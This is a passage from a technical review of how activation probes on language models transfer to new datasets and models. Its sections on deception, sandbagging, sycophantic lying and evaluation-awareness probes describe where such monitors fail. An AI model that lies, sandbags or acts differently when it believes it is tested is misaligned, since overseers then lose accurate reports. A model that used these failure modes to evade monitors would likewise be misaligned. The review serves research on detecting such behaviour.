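$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random directions at least as far from 0.5 as the probe}\}}{K+1}.$$

If the researcher fixed the sign in advance and only cares about high AUROCs, they can count just the directions that score at least as high as the probe.

Testing a probe at many layers requires a correction, because the best layer can score well above 0.5 by chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrained probes on shuffled labels for four models and tested them on four styles of medical text. The shuffled-label probes had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but in one case the best layer reached 0.622. The probes trained on real labels had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77, still clearly above that maximum.

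One correction compares the probe's highest AUROC over the layers with the highest AUROC of each null draw over the same layers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this kind of test for the largest difference among many features. The null draws should be about as similar from layer to layer as the real directions, because drawing a new direction at each layer gives the null more independent chances at a high AUROC and makes the test too strict.

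Holm's method instead corrects the p-values of the individual layers. With 21 layers, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The correction requires many random directions. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, which becomes 0.21 after correction, so no layer could be significant. With 2,000, the smallest possible adjusted value is about 0.01.

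### A probe for conflicts between context and memory

Yen's study shows how much the null can change a conclusion. Some fact-checking systems have a language model split a passage into short claims and then check each one. Yen wanted to know whether the model sometimes replaces what the passage says with what it remembers, and whether it does so through the same internal process as in ordinary question answering.

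The passages were short biographies of well-known people, and in 176 of them Yen had altered a year. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split them into claims under an instruction that allowed it to correct errors. Among the claims that contained either year, the model restored the original year in 108 and copied the altered one in 62. Under a neutral instruction, it restored the original year in only 4 of 186 claims with a year, so the instruction that allowed corrections caused most of them.

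Yen trained the probes on a different task, detecting whether a passage conflicted with the model's memory. At each layer, Yen fitted a logistic regression to 852 activations from NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which the correct answer may have been replaced by a wrong one. Yen then applied the probes, without retraining, to the last token of each claim from the biographies.

There were two main tests. One compared 67 claims that contradicted their passage with claims that the passage supported. The other, the matched contrast, compared the 108 restored years with the 62 copied ones. Both sides of the matched contrast came from the same altered biographies and the same instruction. The AUROCs at some of the 21 layers tested were:

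| Layer | Contradicted or supported | Restored or copied year | 97.5th percentile of random directions, restored or copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 28 (last) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The last column shows that the evidence of transfer is weaker than the probe's AUROCs alone suggest. At layer 28, the probe's AUROC of 0.98 has a 95% interval of 0.96 to 0.99, but the middle 95% of 1,000 random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims. The range was similarly wide at other layers, so an AUROC of 0.84 or even 0.91 is unremarkable.

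The AUROC also changed little when the model split the biographies again five times with some randomness. Its standard deviation was at most 0.025 at any layer. This stability isn't evidence that the probe detects conflict, since a random direction that happens to separate the claims would be just as stable.

Before running the nulls, Yen had decided that the probe would need to beat them at half of the layers or more to support a general claim of transfer. It came nowhere near this against random directions. Yen then drew 2,000 new directions in each of three ways and corrected for the 21 layers. Only layer 28 was ever significant, with these adjusted p-values:

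| How the random directions were drawn | Contradicted or supported | Restored or copied year |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Covariance of the NQ-Swap activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Covariance of the claims' activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The third null is the strictest because it gives more weight to the directions in which the claims vary most, which may separate the classes even if they are unrelated to conflict. The data do not determine which null is right, so the result at layer 28 is suggestive at best.

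The claims were evidently easy to separate in many ways. Probes trained directly on them had AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 at every layer on both contrasts, and also reached 1.00 on a control that only required identifying which version of a biography a supported claim came from. A separate language model that checked whether each claim contradicted its passage had an AUROC of 0.998 on the matched contrast.

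Yen considered other explanations for the layer-28 result. The probe might distinguish recalling a fact from copying one, whether or not the two conflict. On claims where the model either restated the passage or added remembered details that didn't contradict it, the layer-28 probe had an AUROC of only 0.665, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although the two tests used different kinds of claim. The layer-28 probe scored 0.76 on the control for the version of the biography, so part of its signal may come from the text or the instruction. Yen didn't test whether the last layer was just reflecting the model's next-token prediction.

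### When random directions stay near 0.5

Random directions don't always do this well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tests whether models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. It builds a difference-of-means probe from 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair says the user is real and the other says the user is an AI evaluator. It then applies the probe to 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 from real conversations.

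In all six models, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, with little spread in any model, so an AUROC above 0.7 is much better evidence here than it would be on Yen's claims. But there were only ten random directions per layer, which is too few to estimate the 97.5th percentile or to get a p-value below 0.09.

Other studies of evaluation awareness have found wider null distributions. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on 120 held-out texts labelled as coming from testing or deployment, and it had an AUROC of 0.814. Ten random directions at the same layer averaged 0.476 with a standard deviation of 0.102, about twice what would be expected from the size of the test set alone. The probe scored well above the random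 directions, but Feng and colleagues chose the layer by its AUROC on the same 120 texts.

Noël examined published results on the same collection of texts. These used the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 in either direction across all layers, so chance alone produces a distance far from zero. Noël rebuilt the directions with randomly swapped labels, and these reached 70% to 116% of the published distances. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published distance was 0.190, while directions with swapped labels averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the prompts were formatted.

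The studies used different models, test data and tokens. Heidari and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, while Noël averaged over the prompt's tokens. It isn't clear which of these differences made the null narrow in one case and wide in another, so a null from one study can't be reused for new data, even when the concept is the same.

### Comparing with a target-trained probe

The target-trained probe needs labelled examples from the OOD dataset that are not also used to compute its AUROC. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying and colleagues split each OOD dataset in half, trained the target probe on one half and computed the transferred probe's AUROC on the other. Testing both probes on that second half gives a fair comparison.

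With little data, researchers can use cross-validation, for example by splitting the dataset into five folds and scoring each one with a probe trained on the other four. They should then compute the AUROC within each fold and average the results. If a fold has extra positives, the other four have fewer, which tends to lower the scores of the probe trained on them. Pooling the scores from all the folds therefore lowers the AUROC. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements in reading, pooled AUROCs on shuffled labels averaged 0.41 for one task when the folds were unbalanced. With balanced folds and AUROCs computed separately for each fold, the averages on comparable tasks were 0.49 to 0.51.

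Splitting paired examples between the training and held-out sets can cause a much larger error. Each NQ-Swap example in Yen's training data had two versions, one with a conflict and one without. An earlier analysis split the data row by row, so one version could be in the training set and the other in the held-out set. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 0.244 with that split and 0.56 when Yen kept both versions in the same set.

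The accuracy fell below chance because the two versions were nearly identical but had opposite labels. A probe fitted to one version tended to give the other the same, incorrect label. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes an extreme case of this effect. Suppose a model attempts a problem twice and succeeds once, and each attempt's score is the success rate of the other attempt. The successful attempt gets 0 and the failed one gets 1, so the AUROC within the problem is 0. If near-copies have the same label instead, leakage raises the held-out result, which is harder to notice.

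Leakage can also distort the choice of layer. With the row-by-row split, selecting the layer by held-out accuracy led to layer 20, where the probe scored 0.63 on the matched contrast. Keeping pairs together removes the leakage but doesn't make this selection method reliable, because held-out accuracy was still higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82).

When two probes are scored on the same examples, their errors are correlated, and the standard error of the difference should allow for it, as *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains:

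$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROCs. Suppose that a transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and a target-trained probe 0.85, on the same 50 examples per class. Their standard errors are 0.049 and 0.039. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.063 for the difference, so the gap of 0.10 could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.045 and the gap is 2.2 standard errors wide. A bootstrap that computes both AUROCs on each resample and records their difference takes care of the correlation automatically.

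## Results across concept domains

How well a probe transfers depends heavily on the concept and on the training and test datasets. Truth probes can transfer almost perfectly from one kind of factual claim to another, while some deception probes tend to score honest examples in a new dataset as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Most of this evidence comes in transfer tables, which are easy to misread because the test datasets differ in difficulty and size.

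### How to read a transfer table

Reasoning models often write several intermediate answers while working through a problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each of these answers is correct. The table below shows results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek. It covers school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), a harder competition (AIME) and multiple-choice logic puzzles (KnowLogic). Each row is a training dataset, except the last, which gives the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same kind of data.

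| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The diagonal shows how each probe scores on the dataset it was trained on, which gives an estimated ceiling for that dataset. KnowLogic's ceiling is only 0.67, so even a probe that transferred perfectly would score low there. The MATH probe's 0.63 on KnowLogic is therefore a good result, while the GSM8K probe's 0.56 is a poor one. A probe can exceed the estimated ceiling, as the MATH probe did on GSM8K, where it scored 0.83, slightly more than the GSM8K probe.

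All cells in a column use the same test data, so any difference between them comes from the probes. Along a row, the probe is the same but the test datasets differ in difficulty. The MATH probe is never more than 0.04 below the ceiling, even though its AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.63 across the row.

To compare cells from different columns, you can work out how much of the ceiling's advantage over chance the probe keeps:

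$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5}{\mathrm{ceiling}-0.5}.$$

The ratio is 0.76 from MATH to KnowLogic, 0.71 from KnowLogic to MATH, and 0.35 from GSM8K to KnowLogic. It becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to 0.5, so it should accompany the AUROCs, not replace them.

Transfer tables are often asymmetric. The KnowLogic probe scored 0.77 on GSM8K, but the GSM8K probe scored only 0.56 on KnowLogic. Much of that gap comes from different ceilings, which the scores fall short of by 0.05 and 0.11 respectively. Asymmetry can remain after correcting for ceilings if the classes in dataset A differ only in the concept, while those in dataset B also differ in an obvious cue, such as length. A probe trained on A has to use the concept, so it works on B, but a probe trained on B may rely on the cue and fail on A. High values along a row therefore suggest that the training data isolate a useful direction,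 while high values down a column suggest that the test data are easy.

A cluster is a group of datasets whose probes transfer to one another. If similar datasets are next to each other in the table, a cluster appears as a square block of high values around the diagonal. The mathematics datasets form a rather loose cluster, since the logic probe did better on AIME than either mathematics probe.

The AIME column is the least reliable. It has 323 intermediate answers from only 30 problems, and the accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report imply that only about 40 of those answers were correct. If the answers were independent, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 would be about 0.04. Answers to the same problem are not independent, so the true standard error is probably higher.

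### Answer correctness

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their probes transfer well within mathematics but not reliably between logic and mathematics. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The logic probe lost 0.05 and 0.10 on the two larger mathematics datasets and nothing on AIME. Only the transfer from GSM8K to KnowLogic came close to failing.

The boundary between logic and mathematics is no clearer in the other five models they tested. On MATH, probes trained on logic puzzles had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.89, and probes trained on GSM8K had 0.74 to 0.90. In one model, QwQ-32B, transfer within mathematics was itself poor, with an AUROC of 0.55 from MATH to GSM8K. (The tables for these five models repeat the 8B model's diagonal values, so the drops printed in them aren't meaningful.)

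Two features of the design limit comparison with other work. The probes read the last layer, which transferred worst across tasks in the layer sweep by Stacey and colleagues. The GSM8K probe is also a small neural network, whereas the MATH and KnowLogic probes in the table are linear.

Other correctness probes, including those of Braun and colleagues and Bhandari and colleagues, also had moderate losses and moderate ceilings, well below the ceilings for simple true and false statements. One likely reason is that a model can be confidently wrong, and its activations may then look much as they do when it is right.

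### Truthfulness

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using their five FLEED sets (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth), the sycophantic set and the expectation-inverted set. They also tested the probes on three existing deception benchmarks. The main results were:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
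| Each dataset | Held-out data from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |

All the ceilings are above 0.95, so raw AUROCs can be compared across columns. The five truth types form a clear cluster. The ethical set is the most informative of them because its format is different, which means a shared template alone can't explain transfer between it and the others. On the three deception benchmarks, which use the model's own responses, transfer from the truth types was selective.

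On the sycophantic set, an AUROC of 0.55 means the probes probably pick up some signal, but far too little to be useful. That set has about 4,000 examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.01 at chance level. The expectation-inverted set has only about 600 examples and a standard error of about 0.02, so the same value there is barely distinguishable from chance.

Truth probes for medical statements also transfer more consistently to near datasets than to far ones. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes transferred across medical specialties and writing styles, including questions written by patients, but transfer to other corpora varied. Absolute AUROCs differed considerably between specialties, so a single AUROC for a medical dataset may not show that a probe performs poorly in one of them.

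### Why some rankings are reversed

The expectation-inverted probe's AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary truth follows from how Ying and colleagues built the dataset. The relevant properties of a statement are whether it is true and whether it is what the user asked for.

| Prompt | Statement | What the user expects? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True | Yes | Honest |
| Ordinary | False | No | Lie |
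| "Pretend you're a dishonest person" | True | No | Lie |
| "Pretend you're a dishonest person" | False | Yes | Honest |

Let $T$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $E$ be 1 for an expected statement and −1 for an unexpected one. Suppose a probe's score for honesty is $aT+bE$ plus noise. With the ordinary prompt, $T$ and $E$ are equal, so the score is $(a+b)T$, and the probe ranks the statements correctly if $a+b$ is positive. With the dishonest prompt, $E=-T$, so the score is $(b-a)E$, and the ranking is correct if $b-a$ is positive.

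Training on the expectation-inverted set therefore requires only that $b$ is larger than $a$. A probe can do this by ignoring expectations and giving truth a negative weight, for example $a=-1$ and $b=0$. It would then do very well on its own dataset but rank ordinary statements backwards.

In this simplified picture, a probe that used only truth would have an AUROC near 0 on the FLEED sets, and one that used only expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The actual value of 0.28 suggests that the probe uses both and that the negative weight on truth has the larger effect, although the activations may also differ between the two prompts in ways this picture doesn't include.

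Transfer in the opposite direction is harder to explain. FLEED probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set. They would score near 1 if they detected only expectations, and near 0 if they detected only literal truth and the dishonest prompt didn't affect how the model represents it. So either the two signals roughly cancel or the prompt changes how the model represents the statements.

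A reversal doesn't require the model to represent anything about truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of baselines for probing, trained a classifier on the wording of statements that one number is larger than another. Its accuracy was 0.00 on statements that one number is smaller than another. A statement in the first dataset is true if the first number is larger, but the same pattern makes a statement in the second dataset false, so a classifier that learns the pattern gets every answer wrong.

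Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes had accuracies of 0.07 on Llama-2-13B and 0.55 on Llama-2-70B for the same transfer. The smaller model's probe behaved almost exactly like the wording classifier. But wording doesn't explain all transfer between these datasets. When the training data were statements about cities, with and without negation, and the test data were negated statements about Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier was at chance (0.50) while the probes reached 0.96 and 0.99.

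If a pair of datasets gives an AUROC below 0.5, researchers should look for a feature that correlates with the label in opposite directions in the two datasets, starting with a text-only baseline for the same pair.

### Deception

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes that separated honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B. A test in August 2026 reproduced the published values from Apollo's released scores. It then applied a similar method to five smaller models: Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion.

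The test used three of Apollo's datasets. In roleplaying, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. In insider trading, it hides an illegal trade. In sandbagging, it deliberately does badly on a test. For each model, the researcher trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 cross-dataset AUROCs in total.

On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. The mean across the 30 cross-dataset tests was 0.468, and 11 of the 30 were below 0.5.

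That mean is close to chance, but it includes one very unusual cell of the table. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.273 (Gemma-2-9B). Without these five values, the mean of the other 25 is about 0.52. A mean AUROC is generally a poor summary when some rankings are reversed, since 0.2 and 0.8 average to 0.5 even though both directions carry information. A table should include the number of cells below 0.5 as well as the mean.

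The reversal is too large to be an accident of which sandbagging examples were in the test set, because the standard errors were at most 0.016. That leaves other explanations open:

- **Format.** The roleplaying responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. A probe could learn a feature of style in the first dataset that has the opposite relation to the label in the second.
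- **Shortcuts.** Probes trained on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging data, even on the model with 1 billion parameters. It's unlikely that such a small model knows the answers well enough to recognise deliberate mistakes so reliably, so the classes probably differ in some simpler way.
- **Arbitrary directions.** When classes are that easy to separate, a random direction can also have an AUROC far from 0.5. All five models reversed the ranking, which would happen one time in 32 if each model's ranking were a coin toss. But the models all read the same texts, so they are not five independent tests.

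The 70B model wrote all the responses, so the small models only read them, and their probes had to detect another model's deception. This keeps the text constant across models, but it doesn't test whether a small model's activations reveal its own lies.

The reversal may also depend on details of the method. Yoo and Skapars trained on roleplaying responses from the same collection, also with Llama-3.1-8B, and got an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging. They read layer 15, whereas the five-model test read a layer 27.5% of the way through each model, which is about layer 9 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also selected responses somewhat differently.

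In a further experiment, they restricted the probe to the 14 principal components that a probe trained on sandbagging relied on most, but still learned the weights from the roleplaying data. The AUROC on sandbagging fell below 0.5, which suggests that some of the components that separate the sandbagging responses have the opposite relation to deception in the roleplaying data. These components could also reverse the full probe's ranking, depending on how much weight they get.

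Apollo's results are not in direct conflict with these. Its probe learned from pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, not from one of the three test datasets, and the model was much larger. Bajwa and Poesio reused the design with paired instructions on Llama-3.1-8B, which makes a closer comparison:

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired instructions | AI Liar | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.992 |
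| Paired instructions | Roleplaying | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.706 |
| Paired instructions | Roleplaying | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.964 |
| Roleplaying | Insider trading (confirming a false account) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.874 |
| Roleplaying | Insider trading (first report) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.706 |
| Roleplaying | Sandbagging | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.606 |
| Roleplaying | Sandbagging, earlier layer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |

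The first two rows show the best of Bajwa and Poesio's five probes on each test set. The third row is from Apollo, the next three are from Yoo and Skapars, and the last is from the five-model test.

The results in the first two rows differ sharply. In the training data and in AI Liar, the assistant's words are identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the context differs. In the roleplaying set, the context is the same and the answers differ. A probe that has learned to detect a deceptive context cannot tell the two roleplaying answers apart, so its high AUROC on AI Liar is a poor guide to its performance on roleplaying. AI Liar also has only 54 examples.

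Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the difference between AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.964 on roleplaying. This is plausible, but they tested on an honest and a deceptive completion for each question, while Apollo scored the 70B model's own responses, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Changing the language can lower a probe's AUROC much less than changing the situation. In *Rift* (2026), a study of how lies affect a model's activations, probes trained on lies in English had a mean AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even with length matched. Moving between lies told in a roleplay and lies told in a bluffing game lowered the mean to 0.873 within the same family of models. The perfect transfer across scripts rules out most cues from vocabulary, but the probes could still be detecting a trace of the request to lie, which could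 be similar in every language.

### Gender and general language benchmarks

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* extends the transfer tables to two families of datasets that don't involve honesty. Ying and colleagues used these datasets to test a measure of similarity between probe directions, and unrelated tasks are as useful as related ones for that test. Transfer varied widely within both families, but an AUROC means something different in each.

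The six gender datasets differ in whose gender is labelled. In two collections of tweets and one of descriptions of happy moments, it is the author's. In a collection of biographies and two sets of sentences with pronouns, it is that of someone in the text. A probe trained on the second kind could succeed by detecting pronouns such as "she", which may not help it predict the gender of a tweet's author. A low AUROC when a probe is trained on one kind and tested on the other wouldn't show that the model lacks a general representation of gender, because the probe might have succeeded in training without using one.

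Most of the general benchmarks don't share a label. They include film and product reviews labelled by sentiment, news articles and encyclopedia entries labelled by topic, and tests of inference, reading comprehension and practical common sense. The two review datasets most clearly share a concept, sentiment, so transfer between them is an ordinary OOD test.

When a probe trained on film reviews is tested on news topics, its AUROC measures whether, for example, articles about sport tend to lie further along the direction for positive sentiment than articles about business. The choice of positive class is arbitrary, and swapping the topics would turn 0.7 into 0.3, so only the distance from 0.5 is meaningful. An AUROC near 0.5 is what you would hope for if the two concepts are unrelated. An AUROC far from 0.5 could point to overlapping directions or to shared features of the text, and comparing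 it with the results for random directions would show whether it is unusual.

The inference benchmark, RTE, has only 552 examples, and Ying and colleagues used half of each dataset for testing. With about 138 test examples per class, the standard error at chance level is about 0.035, so values between 0.43 and 0.57 in the RTE column could come from sampling alone. Most of the other datasets have 4,000 examples, which narrows this range to about 0.47 to 0.53.

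### Language proficiency and rhetorical questions

Some concepts come in degrees, so AUROC doesn't apply directly. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict foreign-language writing ability on a scale from beginner to advanced. They used nine collections of essays in seven languages and seven embedding models.

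Their measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the predicted levels with the labels and penalises large errors more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays with true level $i$ and predicted level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if predictions and labels were unrelated. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The averages over all models, probe types and layers were:

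| | In-distribution | One collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Essay, sentence and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' advantage over the three measures of length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Length alone may therefore have been enough to achieve most of the performance that still transferred.

But the drop in kappa probably overstates how much worse the probes became at ranking essays. The in-distribution test pools all nine collections, which have different mixes of levels. Nearly all the Italian essays, for example, are at the second or third of the five levels, while three quarters of the essays in one English collection are at the top two. A probe can raise its kappa on the pooled test by recognising which collection an essay comes from, but this doesn't help when the test contains only one collection. Kappa also depends on the predicted level, so a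 probe that ranks a new collection correctly but places every essay one level too high gets a lower kappa, though its AUROC would be unaffected. Raters also assigned levels in different ways, and in one Portuguese collection the label is the level of the course the student was taking.

A probe can also have a moderate AUROC on a new dataset and still rank the examples differently from a probe trained on that dataset. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), probes for rhetorical questions had AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on a second dataset, only modestly lower than on their own. But in the deeper layers, the rank correlation between their scores and those of probes trained on the second dataset was often 0.5 or lower. AUROC measures only how often a probe scores a positive example above a negative one, so two probes can place different questions at the top and still have similar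 AUROCs. The overlap between their top-ranked examples is therefore worth checking separately for anyone who plans to review those examples.

### Which patterns recur

A high in-distribution AUROC is weak evidence that a probe will transfer. This is the best-supported pattern, and it appears in every domain with a shared label, across different models and types of probe. The size of the drop is much less consistent, even for a single concept. Deception probes range from almost no loss to a reversed ranking on Llama-3.1-8B.

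Changing the subject also tends to lower AUROC less than changing how the text was produced or what makes an example positive. The truth types, the medical specialties and the languages in *Rift* all fit this pattern, as does the contrast between AI Liar and roleplaying. The evidence is still mostly observational, because the harder pairs usually differ in several ways at once. ProbeDrift provides a counterexample from answer correctness, where training on another question-answering dataset sometimes gave worse results than training on summaries.

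Reversed rankings have appeared in several unrelated settings, including negation, number comparisons and instructions to be dishonest. A feature that changes sign could plausibly explain these cases. The reversal from roleplaying to sandbagging has no such explanation yet, and it did not recur in the closest comparable experiment.

Ying and colleagues found the separation of sycophantic lying from other kinds of truth in several models, but with only one dataset design. The results for gender and the general benchmarks come from a single study of one model at one layer, so they are weak evidence of what AUROC to expect on a new dataset.

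## Results across models

Researchers can rerun a test on another model with newly trained probes to see whether it gives the same pattern, or they can check whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The pattern can recur in every model even if no probe works on a model it wasn't trained on, because each model may store the same information along different directions.

### Rerunning the test on other models

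The transfer table for Llama-3.1-8B showed a pattern similar to the truthfulness results of Ying and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B. In the August 2026 deception test, the ranking reversed from roleplaying to sandbagging in all five small models. These replications make it unlikely that a quirk of one model explains the results, but they largely reuse the same data, so a quirk of the datasets still could.

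In-distribution, larger models are reliably easier to probe. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with up to a million labels each. On true and false statements, the results for the Qwen2.5 family closely followed

$$1-\mathrm{AUROC}=0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The error, $1-\mathrm{AUROC}$, fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, or by about 14% per doubling. The rate varied by family, from 7% per doubling in Ministral-3 to 24% in Qwen3.5. Larger models also needed fewer labels. Getting halfway from chance to the lowest achievable error took 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest. These figures are for a probe that reads every layer and token, but a linear probe on the last token followed the same kind of curve.

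Wu and Wei tested on held-out data from the training datasets, so their results measure the ceiling, not transfer. A higher ceiling can make a larger model look better at transfer than it is. Suppose a probe trained on another dataset has an AUROC of 0.75 on the smallest model and 0.80 on the largest, where the ceilings are 0.82 and 0.94. The probe on the smallest model achieves 78% of the ceiling's margin over chance (0.5), while the probe on the largest achieves only 68%.

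The little evidence on how model size affects OOD results is mixed. In Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's study of writing ability, larger models generally gave more accurate probes in-distribution, but out of distribution the best model changed irregularly from layer to layer. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports lower AUROCs in smaller models for evaluation-awareness probes tested on a second dataset.

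### Base and chat versions

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model that can follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual truth (the FLEED sets without the ethical one) in both versions of several models and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. They conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of truth in activation space, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

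The Qwen results weaken the general claim because the separation there depended on using a penalty of 1. The Llama figures above also come from that penalty, but the effect in Llama apparently doesn't depend on it. If post-training had simply moved one kind of lie far from the others, the penalty shouldn't matter much. The dependence in Qwen could instead mean that several directions fit the training data and that post-training changes which one the classifier learns.

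The evidence supports a drop in transfer in the Llama models, but does not show whether post-training reduces transfer in general. The link to sycophantic behaviour is more speculative, because the experiment measured how well probes could detect the lies and did not test why the model tells them.

### Why copying the weights fails

The most obvious obstacle to moving a probe between models is that their activations can differ in size. An activation has 2,048 entries in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe's weight vector from one doesn't fit the other.

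Equal sizes don't solve the problem, because the axes are arbitrary. Suppose somebody rotates every activation of model A, so that $h_B=Rh_A$, and adjusts the rest of the model to compensate. The outputs stay the same, but the old probe now computes $w^\top Rh_A$ instead of $w^\top h_A$. The correct probe for the new model is $Rw$, since

$$(Rw)^\top(Rh_A)=w^\top h_A.$$

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models always give the same output scores, then under standard assumptions an invertible linear map, possibly with a shift, turns the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. Real models agree only approximately, and their earlier layers may differ in more complicated ways, but the theorem gives some reason to look for a linear map between their activations.

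Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied probe weights between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. The copied probes performed at chance on trivia questions.

### Three ways to align two models

Alignment methods need texts that both models have read, but no labels for the target model. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, use a rotation:

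1. Run 600 ordinary sentences through both models and save one activation per sentence from each, at the same relative depth.
2. Subtract each model's mean activation.
3. Find the rotation $R$ that brings the source activations $a_i$ as close as possible to the target activations $b_i$, by minimising $\sum_i\lVert Ra_i-b_i\rVert^2$. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ are these activations, and $B^\top A=USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the answer is $R=UV^\top$.
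4. Use $Rw$ as the probe on the target model.

If the activations differ in size, $R$ is no longer a full rotation, but it still preserves lengths and angles within the part of the space that the sentences cover.

Lee and Kondor train a set of probes on the source model, find the few directions that these probes depend on, and use regression to match only those directions between the two models.

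Bakker and Louizos avoid a map altogether. They pick several hundred anchor texts and describe every new text by its angle to each anchor:

$$r_j(x)=\arccos\frac{g(x)^\top g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_j)\rVert},$$

where $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and $a_j$ is the $j$-th anchor. With 300 anchors, every model yields 300 numbers in the same order, whatever its size, and rotating the activations doesn't change them. A probe trained on these numbers in one model can therefore run unchanged on another. It isn't a linear probe on the activations, because the angles are a nonlinear function of them.

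In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B judged the safety of their own answers by choosing between two options, and probes predicted either the model's choice or the correct one. Anchoring raised the mean cross-model AUROC from 0.639 to 0.843. AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.94 for the model's choice and from 0.54 to 0.75 for the correct choice. Some individual results varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of up to 0.17, so the averages are approximate.

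### How well aligned probes work

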